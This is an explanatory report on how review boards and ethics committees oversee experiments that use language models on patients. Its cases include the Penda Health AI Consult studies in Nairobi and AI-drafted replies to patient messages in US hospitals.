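# Whether human subjects review boards can govern language model experiments on patients

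## What a review board is, and which projects reach it

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines research on people before it starts and decides whether it may go ahead. Many countries call it a research ethics committee. The United States built its system in the 1970s and 1980s, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which federal researchers left poor Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to see how the disease progressed.

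Hospitals and companies now run experiments on patients with large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models draft doctors' letters, summarize visits, advise clinicians and talk to patients directly, and developers train some of them on patients' records. Review boards examine some of these projects closely, have one member look quickly at others, and never hear of the rest. The level of review depends more on a few legal definitions than on what the software could do to a patient.

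### Members and powers

The main American regulation is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A), which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and last overhauled in 2017. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services, gives the wording that took effect in July 2018.

A board needs at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review. Together, the members must know the relevant law, the institution's commitments and the standards of professional practice. A board that often reviews research on children or prisoners should consider adding someone who has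 worked with them, but the rule has no similar provision for software. A board without anyone who understands language models may invite an expert, who cannot vote.

The board can approve a study, require changes to it, or turn it down. Hospital officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. Once a study is running, researchers must report unanticipated problems. They must also get approval before changing the study, unless a subject is in immediate danger. The board may send someone to watch the research or the consent conversations. It may also suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its requirements or the study "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects".

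Studies that seem harmless get less scrutiny. Under expedited review, the chair or one experienced member can approve a study alone if it carries little risk and belongs to a category on a published list. Only the full board can reject it. Research that qualifies for expedited review also skips the yearly re-examination that riskier studies get, unless the board decides otherwise, so a low-risk LLM study may be reviewed only once, by one person.

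To approve a study, a board must find that its design keeps risks to subjects low and that those risks are reasonable given the benefits and knowledge the study may bring. The board also checks how the researchers will choose subjects, obtain consent, and, where appropriate, protect privacy and monitor the data for safety. When weighing risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and the rule gives effects on public policy as an example. So a board reviewing a trial of an AI tool may consider what the tool could do to patients in the trial, but not what would happen to patients elsewhere if every hospital bought it. Critics of the boards have attacked this limit.

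### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule applies to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by any Federal department or agency" that has adopted it. It covers a hospital's study funded by a federal grant, but not an experiment that a company pays for and runs on its own users, unless some other law applies. The agencies that revised the rule had a chance to widen it, but the final version, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), does not extend to clinical trials without federal funding.

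### The questions, in order

Inside the boundary, a project meets a series of questions, and a "no" to either of the first two ends the matter. (The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) arranges them as a decision tree for AI projects.)

**Is it research?** The rule defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It excludes four activities: journalism and scholarship about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and national security operations. Quality improvement (QI), meaning work to improve care in one institution, is not on that list, but it usually falls outside the definition because its organizers aim to improve their own wards rather than produce generalizable knowledge. Whether a project counts as research therefore depends heavily on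 a statement of purpose written by the people who want to run it.

Institutions then have to turn the definition into practical advice, which is not easy. *IRB Guidance on use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subject Research*, a slide deck by Bird, the IRB director at UT Southwestern, exempts a model from approval if a practitioner builds it purely for personal use, if it is useful only to its own department, or if it is limited to improving workflow or quality. But the slides also classify an algorithm as generalizable if its builders intend it for a broad population or for data not yet collected. By that test nearly every working clinical tool would be research, since a tool must handle new data to be useful on a ward.

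**Does it involve human subjects?** A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses it. "Intervention" includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes, so it doesn't require touching the patient. A living person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates "identifiable private information" about them. The rule gives a medical record as an example of private information, which is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could "readily" find out. De-identified records, which have had names and other listed identifiers removed, normally fall outside the definition.

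Human subjects research is exempt from most Common Rule requirements if it falls into one of eight listed categories. Two of these categories matter most for language models.

One category covers benign behavioral interventions. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and the data must come from their spoken or written responses or from recordings. The intervention has to be "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive", unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and not something the investigator would expect people to find offensive or embarrassing. The researchers must also record the answers without identities, collect only answers whose disclosure could not damage the person, or have a board check the privacy arrangements. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under noise, and dividing a small sum of cash. A federal advisory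 committee reads the rule as requiring only the intervention to be brief, so data collection may go on longer (HHS, 2017). Applying the category to a chatbot that talks to distressed people is something of a stretch, but nothing in its wording excludes software.

The other covers secondary research, meaning new uses of existing information. Investigators qualify if the information is public, or if they record it without identifiers and do not contact or try to re-identify anyone. The exemption also covers some data regulated by HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, whose privacy rules bind hospitals and insurers. If a study involves "only information collection and analysis" and HIPAA regulates the investigator's use of the data as research, health care operations or public health work, the study is exempt even if the data include names. HIPAA still normally requires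 the patient's authorization or a formal waiver of it.

The rule does not specify who decides whether a project is exempt, except where a category requires limited review by a board. Otherwise, an institution can assign the decision to its IRB office or to someone else.

**Is the risk minimal?** A study that reaches this question goes to the board. Risk is minimal when the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than "those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The board counts only the risks the research adds, not those of care that patients would get anyway. This standard suits a blood draw or a questionnaire better than an LLM, because any harm from an LLM would come through a doctor who trusted an incorrect statement, and daily life has no obvious counterpart to that.

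**Can the board waive consent?** The default is that researchers ask each person first. A waiver of consent is the board's permission not to ask, and the board must find and document five things:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study with information in any other form.
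- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The rule does not define "practicably". But if a hospital has asked a patient for broad consent to future research on identifiable records and the patient has refused, no board can waive consent for that use.

### When the software is a medical device

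The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate regulations on boards and consent, which apply based on the product being tested, regardless of who funds the study. In Bird's summary, software is a medical device when it has a medical purpose and achieves it without being part of a piece of hardware. Testing such software in a clinical investigation requires board review, even if the study is exempt under the Common Rule. A Common Rule exemption frees a project only from "the requirements of this policy", meaning the Common Rule itself, which also requires compliance with any other federal law that gives subjects more protection.

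Software is a significant-risk device if it is substantially important in diagnosing or treating disease and could cause serious harm. Its sponsor needs both the full board's approval and the FDA's permission, known as an investigational device exemption. For a device of non-significant risk, the full board reviews the study and itself determines that the risk is not significant. Bird's examples of serious risk include a wrong diagnosis, a false positive, and a failure to start treatment for sepsis or stroke, all of which a language model could plausibly cause.

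The hard cases are in clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. The FDA considers only some of this software a device. The agency publishes a guide for telling which, and Bird warns researchers not to assume that their own tool falls outside the definition.

### One tool, four versions

In an invented example, a hospital wants an LLM to read each patient's chart and draft the discharge summary, the document that goes to the patient and the family doctor. A physician edits and signs every draft. The work has federal support, and the FDA does not treat the tool as a device.

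Researchers first test the model on old notes from which a separate office has removed all identifiers, and they publish the error rate. This is research, but no board has to review it because it has no human subjects. The researchers never interact with the patients and cannot readily tell who they were. If the researchers had removed the identifiers themselves, they would have handled identifiable records, and the study would count as human subjects research. It would still be exempt if they recorded nothing that could be traced to a patient, and the patients would still not be told about it.

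If the names stay in the notes, perhaps because the researchers want to know which patients came back to the hospital within a month, the patients become human subjects. The study can still be exempt if HIPAA governs the researchers' use of the notes and they only collect and analyze information. A more cautious hospital might send it to the board for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Both answers are defensible for the same notes and model. The HIPAA exemption does not apply, though, if the notes go to a company whose use of them HIPAA does not regulate.

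Next, the head of one ward switches the tool on to improve care there, and the staff track whether the summaries get better. Because the aim is local, this is quality improvement and no board reviews it. It is also the first version in which the model can harm a patient, since both earlier studies used old notes. If a draft leaves a blood thinner off the medication list and a tired doctor signs it, a patient goes home with the wrong list. The MRCT Center points out that the same activity might be research if the head of the ward had meant from the start to draw lessons for other hospitals. Publishing the results is evidence of such an aim, but the definition of research does not mention publication.

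Last, the hospital randomly assigns half the wards to use the tool while the other half continue as before, and the researchers compare medication errors and readmissions for a journal article. This is plainly research. The patients are subjects because the researchers have changed their environment for a research purpose, and the doctors may be subjects too if the study records how they edit the drafts. The HIPAA exemption does not apply because the researchers do more than analyze information. The benign behavioral exemption does not apply because the patients have not agreed beforehand and the data come from charts, not from their answers. The trial therefore goes to the board, which has to decide whether a machine-written draft signed by a doctor poses minimal risk. If it does, the board can waive consent on the ground that asking every patient on every ward would make the trial impracticable.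 Otherwise, the researchers have to ask for consent. In either case, the board can require notices to patients or an error rate at which the trial stops.

A patient whose ward uses the tool in a trial faces the same software as a patient whose ward simply switched it on, but only the trial goes to a review board. Whether a project needs review depends first on what its organizers want to learn, and risk matters only for the projects that meet that test. A hospital in a hurry therefore has a reason to skip the trial, even though it would learn less.

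### Three determinations in print

Researchers use a few lines of their published paper to report how their project was sorted, and the projects in three recent papers were sorted quite differently.

In *Large Language Models for Patient Education in Cardiovascular Imaging*, Marey, Pal and colleagues (2026) put 84 questions about heart scans to three chatbots and had radiologists score the answers. They concluded, citing the definition in the Common Rule, that the study had no human subjects, and they did not seek a board's approval. Nobody else checked that conclusion. In their ethics statement they describe the inputs as public patient education materials, but in their methods section they add that some questions came from online patient forums. Their conclusion probably still holds, since people who post on an open forum can hardly expect that nobody will read their posts.

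*An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), tested five models that take images as well as text. Its 33,870 questions were built from the scans and private radiology reports of cancer patients, 2,509 cases in all. The board approved the work and waived consent for retrospective research on electronic health records. The study resembles the discharge-summary study with the names left in, and UCSF took the more cautious course. No model's answer affected anyone's care, so it is easy to accept that the risk was minimal as long as the data stay secure. The researchers report that they kept all patient data on institutional or HIPAA-compliant systems. The protocol numbers begin with 18 and 22, which appear to be years. If so, the board opened both protocols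 well before any of the five models existed. Later amendments may have covered the models, but the ethics statement mentions none.

The third tool was in live use. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* (Mahyoub, Dougherty and Shukla, 2025) describes a system at Virtua Health in New Jersey that reads the concluding section of radiology reports and flags patients with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly. Staff look up the result by a patient's record number. Virtua's board approved the research and waived written consent. The stated grounds are that the risk was no more than minimal, that the researchers could not practically do the study without the waiver, and that it would not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. The board required that subjects receive additional pertinent information "when appropriate".

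Those grounds repeat the regulation almost word for word but omit the finding about identifiable information. There is a decent argument for minimal risk, because a radiologist has already read the scan and recorded the diagnosis, which stays in the chart even if GPT-4o misses it. On 200 records from after the launch, half of them positive, the tool missed no clots and raised a false alarm on about 6 percent of the negatives. Mahyoub and colleagues report a sensitivity of exactly 1.0 with no spread, but the lack of spread is an artifact of their resampling method, and zero misses in 100 cases is still compatible with a true miss rate of around 3 percent. It is unclear from the ethics statement whether Virtua's board considered such figures, or whether it meant its waiver to cover the running service as well as the study of its records.

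### The rules in December 2026

The Common Rule had no section on AI as of June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's continuously updated online edition. The closest provision requires federal agencies to re-examine, at least every four years, what counts as identifiable information and to list technologies that can produce it.

HHS states in its regulatory plan that it is considering a revision that would clarify terms and expand the exemptions, though the extent of the change is not yet known outside the government. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists the item at the proposed-rule stage. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter piece hostile to the plan, quotes the official notice's aim to "redirect protective measures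 toward high-risk activities".

HHS had still not published the wording of the new exemptions by early October, according to *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Research on Humans* (Blizovsky, 2026), an article in Hebrew. The article also reports that the department concedes some studies would get less oversight, and that it wants a rule better suited to health systems where research and quality improvement overlap in everyday care. The discharge-summary tool is an example of that overlap. A wider exemption could end the odd contrast between its randomized and ward versions by removing the randomized version from board review, so that neither would be reviewed.

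The federal office that oversees the boards has shrunk. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, put the staff of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) at about 10 after the spring 2025 cuts, compared with about 40 at full strength, and noted that OHRP had inspected few boards even before the cuts. HHS dismissed the director, Molly Klote, effective July 18, 2025. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reports that Klote had just arranged for a new staff member to study provisions of the 2018 rule. OHRP was still operating in spring 2026, when its *April/May Newsletter* (2026) carried items on training and incident reports.

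Its only outside advisory body, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, ended on March 31, 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the committee's recent work included guidance on AI in human subjects research. Boards can still consult that guidance, but it was never binding, and the committee can no longer update it. The FDA has published documents on AI in devices and in drug applications. The MRCT Center surveyed the federal material in 2025 and concluded that boards needed more specific tools for reviewing protocols.

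### What it takes to govern an experiment

To govern an LLM experiment, a board first has to see the project, which depends on the definitions above and on who applies them. It then has to judge the project, which requires someone at the review who knows how such a model fails and what the failure would do to a patient. It has to set conditions that bind the researchers, above all consent, but also limits on data and plans for monitoring. After approval, it has to follow the project closely enough to notice harm while suspending the work could still help. A board can do some of these things without doing the others. Virtua's board saw the GPT-4o tool and set a condition, but its printed determination doesn't show how it judged the tool's errors or whether anyone reported back.

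## One AI tool in Nairobi clinics, studied first as quality improvement and then as a trial

In 2025 two research teams studied the same AI tool in the same chain of Nairobi clinics, one straight after the other. The same ethics committee approved both studies. For the first, the committee accepted a general consent form that patients sign when they register for care and that permits broad later uses of their data. In the second, research staff asked every patient for written consent. The tool barely changed between the studies, so the difference in consent cannot be due to the software's risk.

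### The tool

Penda Health is a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night and handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but can diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a supervised internship year. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to have an OpenAI model comment on their notes. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4 percent of visits to 47 percent over eight months. Some clinicians skipped the button when a case looked familiar, although a second opinion might have raised something they didn't expect.

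The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically, without a click. Each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name or other identifiers. It then displays the response as a green check mark, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The clinician may click or ignore the yellow bell, but must acknowledge the red pop-up before going on, though without having to follow its advice.

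In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a whoosh and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

### A rollout in random halves

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study as quality improvement. On January 30, 2025, Penda switched on the new version of the tool for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For those without it, the software ran in "shadow mode", in which GPT-4o read their notes and the system logged its alerts without showing them.

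For the first month, clinicians got used to the tool while Penda fixed its faults. From March 1 to April 18, managers pushed clinicians to use it, coaching them one to one and telling each how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers.

OpenAI recruited 108 physicians to grade the notes from 5,666 visits, without telling them which visits had involved the tool. In the main period, they found relative reductions of 16 percent in diagnostic errors and 13 percent in treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Based on the absolute differences Korom and colleagues also report, diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from 57 to 49 percent.

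Error rates that high reflect the graders' judgment as well as the clinics' care. Two physicians grading the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance. Such disagreement tends to hide a difference between the groups more than create one. A bigger worry is that the physicians saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so part of the gain could be better record-keeping.

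The patients reported no clear difference in how they felt. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8 percent of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of those treated without it. Chance could easily explain that gap, and about six in ten patients had no answer on record.

The study's headline figure of 39,849 visits doesn't match the two groups that Korom and colleagues describe, which had 20,589 and 18,990 visits, or 39,579 in total. OpenAI's own account, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), gives the first group as 20,859, with two digits swapped, which does produce the headline total. The discrepancy looks like a slip and doesn't affect the findings.

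### What the form covered

The Ethical and Scientific Review Committee of AMREF Health Africa, a health organization, reviewed and approved the quality improvement study, as did the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County. Kenya's national science commission issued a research license. In the United States, projects labeled quality improvement often do not go before a review board at all.

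The label seems to have mattered for consent instead. The committee gave three reasons for ruling that patients need not consent to this study. The study did not deviate from the care that patients "would otherwise receive" as Penda phased the tool in. All the patient data were routine. The researchers would analyze the data only after Penda had removed the identifiers.

Penda's general consent form covers the use of de-identified data for research and follow-up phone calls. It does not cover which software reads the clinician's notes during the visit. Of 52,409 eligible visits, 40,745 were by patients who had agreed to the form, and the study excluded the other 11,664, more than a fifth, from its analysis.

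But those patients were still part of the rollout. Penda had assigned the tool by clinician, and the software ran at every visit, so refusing the form kept a patient's record out of a research paper but did not stop the model from being used in her consultation. If the 11,664 visits split between the groups as the rest did, close to 6,000 of them had live alerts on the screen, and in most of the others GPT-4o processed the notes without showing alerts.

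The right to withdraw had the same limit. Patients could ask the researchers to remove their data until 15 days after the rollout, and none did. To ask, a patient would have had to know about the study, and the general form was not about this particular study.

The researchers asked clinicians for written consent only for an anonymous survey about AI Consult, because Penda does not ordinarily run such surveys. This follows the committee's reasoning that people consent to whatever the research adds to normal business. Patients signed nothing about AI Consult before it generated comments on their treatment.

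### The same tool, with a signature

On March 11, during the first study, the global health nonprofit PATH announced a stricter test of AI Consult, a randomized trial (PATH, 2025). In its public summary, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), PATH treats it as an open question whether the tool "can safely support health care workers". The trial enrolled its first patients on April 22, four days after the first study ended, and its last on July 16. The Gates Foundation paid for it.

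Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the trial results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics, 52 with the tool and 51 without. This time the clinicians gave written consent to the trial itself, and the researchers excluded the visits of 570 patients whose clinical officer had not consented.

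Before the consultation, research assistants asked patients for written consent, or asked a guardian if the patient was a child. They told patients that a tool incorporating AI would assist clinicians, but did not say which group each patient would be in. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3 percent) declined.

That figure understates patients' reluctance, because anyone unwilling to take follow-up calls had already been counted as ineligible. The tool was tied to the clinician's login, so the model may still have processed the notes of patients who declined and then saw a clinician from the AI group. Study-specific consent told patients about the software and let them stay out of the research, but it is unclear whether it let them avoid the software.

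Asking patients for consent also limited what the trial could show. It left out patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, and those who could not consent because of impaired mental capacity. A missed red alert would matter most for some of these patients. The first study had no such exclusions, and one of the two deaths it reports was of an infant with low oxygen.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

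The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). These counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly worse for the AI group, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool.

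The most likely explanation is the mix of clinics. In the first study, Penda had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic. In the trial, the two groups drew their patients unevenly from the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 percent and 13 percent. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others regardless of the software, the raw comparison partly reflects which clinics each group's patients attended.

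In an invented example, one clinic has a failure rate of 4 percent without the tool and 3 percent with it, and a second clinic has 1 percent without and 0.8 percent with, so the tool helps in both. The AI group has 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, while the control group has 1,000 at the first and 3,000 at the second. The AI group then has 98 failures among 4,000 patients, and the control group has 70 among the same number. The tool looks harmful in the total only because most of the AI group's patients were at the clinic with the higher failure rate.

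The trial's statistical model accounts for this by allowing each clinic and each clinician to have a different failure rate, then estimating the tool's effect after adjusting for those differences. Adjusting for clinicians matters too, because a few clinicians with many failures can distort a raw total.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is not evidence of benefit. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase. Agweyu and colleagues put the likely effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Detecting a modest effect would take far more people, about 139,000, a co-author told Michigan Public. The same article reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not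 statistically significant. That figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds, and it could mislead readers because the AI group had more failures.

As in the first study, the notes improved. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The University of Birmingham's press statement reports that gain in its title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

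Clinicians' earlier exposure to the tool may also help explain why the trial found so little. About half of Penda's clinicians had just received alerts for weeks in the first study, and Korom and colleagues report that these clinicians learned from the alerts. The share of their visits that set off a red alert at the first check fell from 45 percent to 35 percent. Days later the trial randomized clinicians in the same clinics, and many of them must have been the same people, so some of the control group had probably already learned what they could from the tool.

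The physicians' panel also rated 1,000 red alerts, which is the most direct evidence of the quality of the advice. They judged 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 definitely unsafe and inappropriate. About 1 red alert in 24 was bad advice to some degree, delivered in a pop-up that the clinician could not skip. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully and 573 in part, and ignored 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases, presumably in large part because good advice went unused. An ethics committee could use numbers like these to judge such a tool, but they came from the second study, after the committee had approved both studies.

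### Who was watching

During the first study, Penda monitored safety through its ordinary system of patient safety reports. Any staff member could file a report, and Penda's quality team reviewed them. Staff filed 12 reports, seven from the AI group and five from the other group. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three of the reports from the AI group, the tool had failed to suggest something safer. One of those three involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

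Two of the reports concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult who came in with chest pain and a racing heart and saw a clinician in the group without the tool. AI Consult, running in shadow mode, raised several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs, but the clinician saw none of them. The other patient was the infant, who was in the AI group during the first month. The software issued red alerts recommending oxygen, but at that stage alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

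Korom and colleagues count both deaths as potentially preventable with correct use of the tool, which probably gives the tool too much credit. Clinicians in the group without alerts ended about 40 percent of their visits with a red alert outstanding, so a red alert before a death does not show that the software had identified a dying patient. The chest-pain case is still uncomfortable, because the clinic's own system held a warning about the patient and the design of the comparison kept it from the treating clinician.

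The trial had a five-member data and safety monitoring board, an independent group that examines a trial's results as it runs and can recommend stopping it. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients. Research assistants who did not work for Penda phoned patients on days 3 and 14. The investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and the monitoring board within 48 hours. The investigators recorded 33 such events, 27 hospital stays and 6 deaths, and the reviewers attributed none to the tool. The team found and fixed a configuration error that had given some control clinicians access to AI Consult.

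The trial recorded about 34 serious events per 10,000 patients, while the first study had about 3 safety reports per 10,000 visits. These measures differ because the trial counted every hospital stay and death, whatever the cause, while a safety report depends on somebody suspecting that care went wrong. But even though the trial excluded emergencies, it found about ten times as many events because people phoned patients to check for problems. The first study could easily have missed a harm that appeared only after the patient went home.

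Even the trial's monitoring had gaps. It had no preset rule for stopping the trial for efficacy and no preset statistical test of safety, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could provide little evidence about rare harms. After the monitoring board's first meeting, PATH hired two outside academics to calculate how many patients a trial of serious events would need. They arrived at more than 100,000, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial.

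Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, determined that AI Consult fell outside its scope, so the trial needed no equivalent of the FDA's investigational device exemption. The ethics committee was therefore the main outside check on whether the tool was safe enough to try, and such a committee's authority over the software ends when the study does.

### The "study of a rollout" argument

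The case for the lighter consent in the first study is a respectable one, and hospitals elsewhere could make it for almost any LLM they install. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Penda decided to introduce the new AI Consult as part of running its clinics, and would have done so without a study.
2. A clinic may bring in software in stages, without asking patients, and may choose which clinicians get it first.
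3. The patients therefore received the care they would have received anyway.
4. The research only analyzed records that Penda keeps in any case, and the patients in the analysis had agreed to that use.

If all four hold, the study added nothing to the visit that a patient could usefully consent to.

Penda wanted the tool, and no outside company had to persuade it. Penda had built the first version a year earlier, and by September 2024 clinicians were using it in nearly half of visits. The new version fixed a known weakness, which was that people forgot or declined to click.

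Penda split the staff of each clinic at random when it introduced the new version, which is harder to explain as ordinary clinic management. A manager who only wanted to be careful could start with one clinic, or with volunteers. Random assignment is much better than those methods for estimating fairly what the tool does. A later abstract of the study, also titled *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), uses the vocabulary of a trial. It states a hypothesis and describes the clinicians as "block-randomized" to the tool or to usual care. The committee's approval number ends in 2024, apparently the year of the application. If so, the study plan was written before Penda switched the tool on for anyone.

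The random split did help Penda manage its clinics. In the first month, Penda compared the two groups and saw that clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians who could not see any. It learned from this that people were ignoring the alerts, so it began the coaching. A clinic can randomize to run itself better, but this split was also the basis of a research paper. The American definition of a human subject, for example, depends on whether somebody changed a patient's surroundings for research purposes.

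The committee's finding of no deviation depends on what care patients "would otherwise receive". Compared with a clinic that had no AI, nobody in the first study lost anything, and half the patients gained a second check. If the tool would otherwise have launched for everyone, half the patients, including the young adult with chest pain, went without alerts that the system was already producing. The baseline could also be the clinics as they were in 2024. It is unclear whether clinicians in the control group kept the old button. If they lost it, the rollout took a tool away from their patients for 11 weeks. The committee's published reasoning mentions only the rollout itself.

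OpenAI's role further weakens the argument. The company paid for the study, advised on the tool's further development, chose the physicians who graded the notes and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. None of this made a visit more dangerous, but the argument depends on the clinic acting on its own judgment and researchers studying the records afterwards. Here the model's maker was a partner with an interest in a good result. The lead authors work for Penda and hold Penda stock options. In the trial, by contrast, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

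The best defense of the first study is that the committee reviewed it despite its quality improvement label, and approved a tool that advises clinicians and leaves every decision to them. Penda's quality team had also audited 100 randomly chosen uses of the tool's first version and found no harmful advice.

Nearly all patients asked to consent to the later trial agreed, so most patients in the first study would probably have agreed too. A committee that requires signed consent from every patient also gives a clinic a reason to drop the comparison, turn the tool on for all its clinicians and learn much less.

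The audit is the weakest part of this. Penda's own staff produced it, and it covered the version with the button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 uses of that version. They found potentially harmful advice in 115, or 7.8 percent, and in 67 of those cases the clinician adopted at least part of the advice. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

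If the audit had applied the panel's standard to similar cases, it would have had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no concerns, so luck does not explain the gap. The two sets of reviewers must have been judging differently or looking at different kinds of output. The panel rated most of its concerns minor, and a later check found that many of the 37 major ones were judgment calls. If only major concerns count, an audit of that size would find none about one time in 12, which is not very unusual. The audit could therefore rule out frequent serious danger but little else. The committee could not have known the panel's figures, because Penda did not advertise for the panel's physicians until January 30, 2025, the day the rollout began.

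The low refusal rate suggests that few patients in the first study would have minded, though three percent of its visits is still about 1,200. It also shows that asking patients was feasible in these clinics and that the study would have lost few participants by doing so. Asking everyone would have been expensive, however, because the first study included several times as many visits as the trial and had no research assistants to ask them.

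On balance, the argument justifies using the records, which the general form was meant to cover, but it does not justify telling patients nothing about the tool or the random split. Without requiring everyone's signature, the committee could have asked for a notice in the waiting room saying that an AI model was checking some clinicians' notes, that chance decided which, and that Penda and OpenAI were studying the results. Similarly, American boards that waive consent have to consider whether people should be given the relevant information afterwards. A notice would not have let patients avoid the tool, but the trial's consent form may not have done so either.

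## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in US hospitals

One of the earliest uses of LLMs in American hospitals was drafting clinicians' replies to patients' messages. The hospitals called this work quality improvement, so it generally did not go to review boards. In Nairobi, by contrast, an ethics committee reviewed an AI project that its organizers had also called quality improvement.

Nearly 90 percent of US health systems have an online portal where patients can see test results and write to their clinicians (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*). Patients wrote 153 percent more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*), and clinicians often answer them after hours. In April 2023 Epic Systems, whose software stores many US hospitals' medical records, announced a pilot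 in which an LLM would write the first draft of clinicians' replies. Many health systems have since rolled the tool out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

### How a draft becomes a reply

In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe the process at Stanford. The hospital's system passed each incoming patient message to Epic, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, sorted it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own instructions for GPT-4, which wrote the draft. GPT-4 also received the patient's name, age, allergies and a few similar details, and the note from the last clinic visit. The system skipped messages that were not in English,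 had an attachment, or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

The clinician then saw the message and the draft together, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank page. Safety depends on what the clinician does with the draft. In an example from UC San Diego, a patient's knee had recovered but an elbow hurt, and the draft suggested that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, told the patient that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

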